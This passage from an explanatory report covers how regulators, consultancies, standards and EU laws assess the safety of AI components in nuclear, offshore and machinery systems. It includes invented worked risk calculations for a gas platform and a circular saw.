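The second criterion alone is not enough, because the best network anyone can build may still fail dangerously once a month. But a company that considers only the target has no reason to fix a known weakness once it meets the target, even if the repair is cheap. Nobody has established how much data checking or testing is enough for a given level of safety, so the developer cannot follow a list of fixed thresholds. She can instead compare the cost of each further measure with the expected reduction in risk, and stop when the reduction no longer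 justifies the cost.

Reducing risk below the target also gives some protection if the argument for meeting the target is wrong. In the case with 11 ruptures per 100,000 years, the company calculates only 1, so the plant appears to meet its limit without a relief valve. Suppose a valve would fail once in 100 demands and can prevent half of the ruptures that the argument failed to foresee. Installing it would reduce the overall figure to about 5 per 100,000 years, even if the company did not know where its argument was wrong.

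## What regulators, standards and assessors accept

A company that has met its own target must still satisfy its regulator, such as ONR or Havtil. Two studies, one by Adelard for ONR and one by Markussen and colleagues at DNV for Havtil, describe how experienced assessors judge the evidence. Both studies are advice rather than regulation, and neither consultancy measured how often an AI component fails.

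### Advice to Britain's nuclear regulator

Adelard worked from published research, existing standards and its own earlier projects, including example safety cases for a 2023 trial of AI regulation. It describes the whole system around an AI component, including the training data, designers, sensors, valves and operators, and considers which features make a safety case easier or harder to write. It mostly assumes that developers finish training before installation, as on the platform. It thinks a network that keeps learning afterwards would usually be infeasible to justify.

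The study's main finding is that an AI component cannot currently achieve the same reliability as conventional software, whether measured in failures per demand or per year. In the conclusions, Adelard instead writes that nobody can currently show that AI components reach the level expected of conventional technology. The study's arguments support the second claim better, because they concern missing specifications and the limits of testing. These restrict what an assessor can know, so a network could be more reliable than the program it replaces without anyone being able to prove it.

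Adelard makes an exception for the simplest applications but does not say where they end. A network that acts only on demand, starts afresh each time and has a clear criterion for failure could reasonably qualify, because failure-free tests support the same bound on its probability of failure as they would for a conventional program. The finding is much harder to dispute for a network that interprets video or controls a process continuously.

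ONR's policy for computer-based safety systems has two parts, production excellence and independent confidence-building measures. Adelard expects the same policy to apply to AI and sees problems with both parts.

The developer has little settled good practice to follow for production excellence, but she can keep exact records of the data, settings and versions so that she can reproduce the network. Without them she may not be able to, since changing even the order of the training data can significantly change the result. She also has to show that the data are relevant to the plant, accurate, and complete enough to cover accidents and faults in other equipment. Normal operation provides few examples of these, so Adelard suggests that training data may need to contain a higher proportion of dangerous situations than the plant meets. That is sensible for training, but anyone who estimates a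 failure probability from tests has to restore the real proportions or correct for the difference.

The independent assessor can use some ordinary software methods, such as static analysis, which examines program code without running it. Static analysis can prove that the code that runs the network will not crash, but not that the network's outputs are right, so the assessor depends mainly on tests. Developers often split one collection of data into a training set and a test set, and any flaw in the collection then affects both. Adelard gives the example of a model that should find abnormalities in X-rays but learns to recognise the name of the hospital that supplied most of the abnormal ones. This model would appear accurate when tested on images from the same collection.

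Because of these problems, Adelard expects a safety case to depend mostly on the system around the AI. For each hazard, the company can make one of three claims:

- The plant tolerates every possible output of the AI, so a failure of the AI cannot cause the hazard.
- The AI could cause the hazard, but other equipment or a person prevents it.
- The AI could cause the hazard, but it prevents or reduces larger risks, and the remaining risk meets the ALARP rule.

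On the platform, a mechanical stop that keeps the gas outlet partly open could support the first claim for some hazards, and the independent trip supports the second. Under the third claim, a company can use AI that it cannot show to be as reliable as conventional software, provided the total risk is still tolerable.

How much the AI may do on its own also matters. Adelard distinguishes four levels of autonomy: giving information, giving advice, limited control and full autonomy. An AI component with limited control might move a single valve, or change one setting within fixed bounds. One with full autonomy plans sequences of actions across several connected systems. Adelard recommends that regulators and industry first work out how to assess the levels up to limited control. It expects full autonomy to be acceptable only where every possible behaviour of the system is safe, unless assurance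 improves significantly. The platform's network is between limited control and full autonomy, because it moves several valves without human approval but controls only one process.

AI advice can also be dangerous, even though a person makes the decision. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators warn that people may second-guess an AI system, or trust it so much that they stop checking it. In a passage that Adelard quotes, they suggest safeguards such as conventional software, better training and alarms that indicate questionable performance. Adelard adds that a person in the loop is often a "liability sink", responsible for correcting errors that may be hard to recognise.

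British nuclear guidance has long limited how low a probability of failure on demand (PFD) a company may claim for ordinary software, but Adelard does not propose a similar limit for AI. One of its eleven recommendations for research is to agree on a set of principles and work out what evidence would satisfy each. So in March 2026, a company that wanted to use AI at a British nuclear site had no settled list of evidence to collect.

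### Weighing a new risk against an old one

To make the third claim, a company has to compare the risk the AI removes with the risk it adds. The figures in this example are invented. Seal failures in the platform's gas compressor cause 8 deadly explosions per million years, and the company's limit for this accident is 10 per million years. An AI tool would advise the crew on how hard to run the compressor, and good advice would halve the number of explosions. Bad advice could raise the pressure in the downstream pipes until they burst, which would be a new type of accident that could kill the crew.

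Suppose the tool gives dangerous advice once a year, and the crew follows it 1 time in 10. An independent trip then fails 1 time in 1,000, and a relief valve 1 time in 100. If these failures are independent, the frequency of the new accident is

1 × 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.000001 per year

This is 1 per million years. The total falls from 8 to 5, so the tool appears worth having. The table shows how the total changes under other assumptions.

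| Situation | Compressor explosions | Burst pipes | Total per million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI tool | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| The tool works as planned | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| The tool prevents only a tenth of the explosions | 7.2 | 1 | 8.2 |
| The crew follows half of the dangerous advice | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| The crew follows all of the dangerous advice | 4 | 10 | 14 |

The tool does more harm than good if the crew follows more than 40% of the dangerous advice. Adelard warns that users may trust a system because it did well on easy cases, then rely on it where it does badly. A crew that has received good advice for several years could come to follow 40% of the dangerous advice without noticing.

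Unnecessary shutdowns can also cancel the benefit. If each restart has a 1 in 5 million chance of causing a deadly accident, 15 extra restarts a year would add 3 accidents per million years, as many as the tool would otherwise prevent.

The company will never see enough explosions to check these totals, but it can check the tool's benefit by counting seal failures. If twenty similar platforms average one seal failure each per year, the tool should reduce the yearly number of failures from about 20 to 10. If the tool made no difference, a year with 10 or fewer failures would occur about once in a hundred years. This check assumes that the remaining seal failures are no more likely than before to cause an explosion.

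The added risk is harder to check because it depends on how the crew responds to bad advice. Trainers could insert dangerous advice into drills, but the crew may be more suspicious in a drill than at work.

An AI tool that reduces the total risk may still not satisfy the ALARP rule, because the company also has to consider conventional alternatives. Suppose a simple vibration alarm would prevent 40% of the compressor explosions and cause no new accidents. The total would be 4.8 per million years, slightly lower than with the AI tool. Adelard therefore expects the argument for AI to be difficult wherever a conventional system can do the job adequately and reliably.

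The safety argument is easier to make when AI takes people out of danger. For example, a robot could replace 100 trips a year into a radioactive area but break down twice a year and need rescuing. The yearly risk would fall by 80% if each rescue were ten times as dangerous as an ordinary trip, but double if each were a hundred times as dangerous. Adelard therefore wants the analysis to include the work of recovering from failures.

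AI may also be acceptable when a conventional tool can check each answer, such as a proposed component design, before anyone uses it. Adelard thinks this may be justifiable even if the AI fails very often, but that depends on how good the check is. Suppose 999 of 1,000 proposed designs are unsafe and the check wrongly passes 1 in 10,000 unsafe designs. About 9% of the designs that pass are then unsafe, because so few of the proposed designs were safe. If half of the proposed designs were safe, 0.01% of those that passed the same check would be unsafe.

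### What DNV expects offshore

Norway's petroleum regulations mostly describe the result a company must achieve, and Havtil's guidelines refer to standards it can use to do so. Markussen and colleagues explain that most companies follow these standards because otherwise they have to show that their own approach is at least as good. At the end of 2024, no such standard covered the safe use of AI in the petroleum industry, so each company had to meet this burden of proof itself.

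The regulations require companies to set criteria for developing, testing and using new technology. The guidelines refer to DNV's method DNV-RP-A203, which was written mainly for physical components and gives little guidance on software. DNV has since published a recommended practice for AI, DNV-RP-0671. Markussen and colleagues want the industry to agree on common guidelines.

They do not expect AI in safety functions soon, because the logic of these functions is simple and the burden of proof would be heavy. The strict rules for a function with a safety integrity level (SIL) cover all of its software, including the operating system, communication protocols and drivers. A company would have to argue that a trained network meets rules designed for written programs.

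The point about simple logic is close to Adelard's position on conventional alternatives. This agreement is useful evidence of what assessors will accept, but the two positions are not independent findings about AI, because both consultancies work from the same tradition of software standards.

Markussen and colleagues mention that, in the longer term, an AI component could also activate safety barriers that only a person can activate today. Suppose the platform's operator misses 10% of alarms, and an AI component catches half of those. The barrier then fails 5% of the time instead of 10%. But if operators rely on the AI and begin to miss 30% of alarms, the barrier fails 15% of the time, which is worse than before. A company could reasonably add such a component without claiming any extra risk reduction for it, as long as the company checks that the operators stay alert.

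Companies can more easily introduce AI into systems that affect only production, because Havtil's regulations have few strict requirements for them. However, Markussen and colleagues note that advisory software has become more important to safety as people base more decisions on it. A company could therefore introduce a tool to aid production and later depend on it for safety without having assessed it for that purpose.

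In a position paper on AI-enabled systems, DNV (2026) argues that a single assessment before installation is no longer enough. It wants companies to model the whole system, divide the risks into manageable parts and link every safety claim to evidence. They should then keep monitoring the system and updating the evidence for as long as it operates. DNV sells assurance services, so it has a commercial interest in continuous assessment, but there is also a sound technical reason for it, since the wells and sensors around a network like the platform's change while the network stays the same between updates.

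DNV's approach can show that old evidence no longer applies, but it does not replace that evidence quickly. Suppose the company retrains the platform's network every three months. One platform then collects at most three failure-free months for each version, which supports only the claim that dangerous failures occur fewer than 12 times a year. To support a claim of less than one dangerous failure in ten years for each version, the company would need 120 platforms running that version for the full three months without a dangerous failure. With fewer platforms, it has to update less often or argue that each new version is no worse than the last.

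### What the standards ask for

International standards give developers more guidance on AI than they did a few years ago, but they do not provide a way to calculate an AI system's failure probability. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, is the document most closely related to IEC 61508, and it offers guidance without setting requirements. According to Adelard's summary, it covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, and AI used to develop safety functions.

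TR 5469 sorts each application in two ways. Its usage levels describe how closely the AI is connected to a safety function:

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A | It is part of a safety-related system in operation |
| B | Engineers use it to develop a safety-related system |
| C | It is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by causing more demands |
| D | It is outside the safety function and cannot affect it |

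Levels A and B each have two subdivisions, depending on whether the AI can make decisions automatically. The platform's network belongs in level C, since a network that performed badly would place more demands on the trip. To claim level D, a company would have to show that the network cannot affect the trip at all.

The technology classes describe how well existing methods fit the AI. Developers can build and review a Class I component under existing safety standards. For Class II, those standards are not sufficient, but developers can identify additional methods that give the necessary properties. For Class III, nobody can yet identify such methods. A small decision tree that an engineer can read in full might be in Class I. Most neural networks cannot be in Class I. They belong in Class II if an assessor accepts the proposed additional methods, and in Class III otherwise.

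The group that maintains IEC 61508 is also responsible for TR 5469 and its follow-up, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025), from two German federal agencies and a Fraunhofer research institute, compare these documents with car industry standards in *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*. They point out that ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, and UL 4600, on autonomous products, both treat the safety case as central. IEC 61508, TR 5469 and TS 22440 do not consider safety cases, and machinery makers rarely write them.

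Wolny and colleagues believe safety researchers agree that safety cases are the best available approach for AI, although they concede that there is little empirical evidence of their value. They also describe a problem with AMLAS, a popular method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component. A developer might split the claim that a network is sufficiently safe into two claims, that the training data are good enough and that the trained network is correct enough. But how good the data must be depends on how correct the network has to be, so a reviewer cannot check the two claims separately. A numerical target for the network, such as at most one dangerous failure in ten years, would at least define "enough".

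The standard ISO/IEC 42001 describes how an organisation should manage its AI, including how to assess risks and monitor performance. Following it may help a company notice problems earlier, but it does not provide an assessor with a failure rate for any particular neural network.

### Two European laws

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to consider a machine's foreseeable risks, including those from any AI built into it. Some products also need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products before they go on sale. These products include certain safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Wolny and colleagues read this phrase as covering only systems that keep learning in use. On that reading, a network that has finished training would not fall under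 this rule, although it may still need outside approval for another reason.

Under the AI Act, a system built into a product counts as high-risk if it is a safety component and the law covering that product requires an outside assessment. Wolny and colleagues apply this to an AI component that detects people near a machine. If the component keeps learning, it needs an outside assessment and is therefore high-risk. If it does not, the result may depend on whether that type of product has a harmonised standard, which manufacturers can follow to show that they comply with the law. With such a standard, the component avoids the high-risk category, but without one, the same component with the same failure probability may need an outside assessment by a notified body and would then be high-risk.

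Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of their data, keep records, allow for human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an EU amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. Wolny and colleagues' account of how the two laws fit together predates this amendment.

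The AI Act may also matter offshore. Markussen and colleagues advise petroleum companies to prepare for the Act if their infrastructure is critical to the EU's gas supply.

Neither law names a maximum probability for a catastrophic incident. Both set general safety objectives and leave the technical details to standards, as Wolny and colleagues explain. The European Commission has asked the standards bodies to write these standards, but has not said how detailed they must be. Wolny and colleagues also object that nobody has given a structured argument that a product meeting all the legal requirements would be safe. A company could therefore comply with both laws and still lack the probability figure that its own risk limit requires.

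### How close machinery is to an AI safety function

Wolny and colleagues give examples of AI that could one day perform a safety function in machinery, such as a system that watches the danger zone around a circular saw. In 2025, some of these systems were already in use as assistance functions, which support the existing protection without replacing it. A German research project had recommended safety cases for AI in machinery, but no detailed worked example was available.

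A rough calculation shows why it matters whether a detector is an assistance function or a safety function. Suppose a worker's hand enters the saw's danger zone ten times a day on 200 days a year. A detector that missed 1 hand in 1,000 would miss two a year, and one that missed 1 in 10,000 would miss one every five years. As an assistance function, either detector would still prevent most of the injuries that the existing guard doesn't, and the manufacturer would not have to prove a failure rate. To remove the guard and allow no more than one missed hand in 1,000 years, the manufacturer would have to show a miss rate of 1 in 2 million. That would take about 6 million failure-free tests with realistic hands, gloves, lighting and sawdust.
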